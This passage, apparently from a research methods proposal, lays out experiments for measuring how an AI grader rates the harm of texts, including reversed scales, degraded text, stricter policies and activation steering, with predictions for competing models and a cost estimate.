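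- **Degraded text** should reduce discrimination without moving the criteria. *Noise-Response Calibration* describes a method of altering the words of a text by increasing amounts and testing whether a grader's performance declines. For harm ratings, the changes should not systematically remove the most alarming words, which would make every text seem milder.
- **A clearer description of one boundary**, such as the one between 6 and 7, should reduce the noise in that criterion if it had any.
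- **A reversed scale**, with 10 for harmless, should reverse the ratings. Dong and colleagues did something similar by asking whether using a tool was a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act turned out to be mostly a preference for the word "No".
- **Random wording of one boundary** should add criterion noise on purpose. On each call, the prompt would describe the boundary between 6 and 7 in one of two ways, one stricter than the other. If the fitted model doesn't detect this added noise, its failure to find noise under the normal prompt means little.

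The team should also run the normal prompt a second time and analyze the two runs as if they were different conditions. Any large criterion shift between them would reveal a problem with the method or a change in the model.

For open-weight graders, steering could replace a stricter policy as the way to shift the criterion. Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by adding a direction to models' internal activations. When they trained models to imitate their steered versions, the criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers changed both, so it would be a poor way to shift the criterion alone.

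The ratings from the normal prompt and from a stricter policy should go into one joint fit. Under a single decision rule, the corrected law has 26 parameters for the normal prompt alone. The joint fit has 27 if the stricter policy moves all the criteria by the same amount, 35 if each criterion's average can move separately, and 52 if everything can change. Comparing these three versions by AICc shows how simple the policy's effect is.

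### What each view predicts

| Condition | Fixed criteria | Corrected law | Single offset | No observer with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | Fixed-criterion model wins, and d' is constant or changes linearly across cutoffs | Corrected law wins, and d' dips at the noisier cutoffs | One offset and shared thresholds are enough, and any misfit points to a faulty rubric or scale | The winning model predicts new kinds of text poorly |
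| Stricter policy | Criteria move, perhaps by different amounts | Average criteria move, but their noise stays the same | All thresholds move equally | Order and spacing of texts change too |
| Degraded text | Harm levels move closer together | Harm levels move closer together, and criterion noise stays the same | Harm levels move closer together, and the offset stays the same | Criteria appear to move too |
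| Clearer boundary between 6 and 7 | That criterion may move, but d' there stays the same | d' rises at that cutoff only | A shared threshold may move, but the offset stays the same | Ratings change elsewhere on the scale |
| Reversed scale | Ratings reverse | Ratings reverse, except for any bias from Rule 1 or 2 that follows the numbers | Ratings reverse, and the offset changes sign | Favorite numbers stay common |

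The clearer boundary best tests whether criteria are fixed or vary, because noise in the impressions affects every cutoff and so could not easily explain a rise in d' at only one. The stricter policy is a better test of the single offset, because the Rasch model allows only one number to change. If a prediction fails, the model's defenders could revise the rubric, so the team should agree beforehand on how many revisions to allow.

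Degrading the text does little to distinguish the first three views, but it could provide evidence against all of them. If the criteria appear to move whenever the text becomes harder to read, discrimination and criterion are not separate properties of that grader. Only the design with several texts in one call can detect random shifts shared by all the criteria.

Grading 4,000 texts at each of five levels takes 20,000 gradings per condition. The normal prompt, its repeat and the five changes make seven conditions, or 140,000 gradings. If each grading uses 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, the total is $700, though a grader that writes long explanations could cost many times more. If the grader answers directly, its token probabilities could be read instead of repeating the runs, as Wang and colleagues did, but the test would still need the same number of texts.
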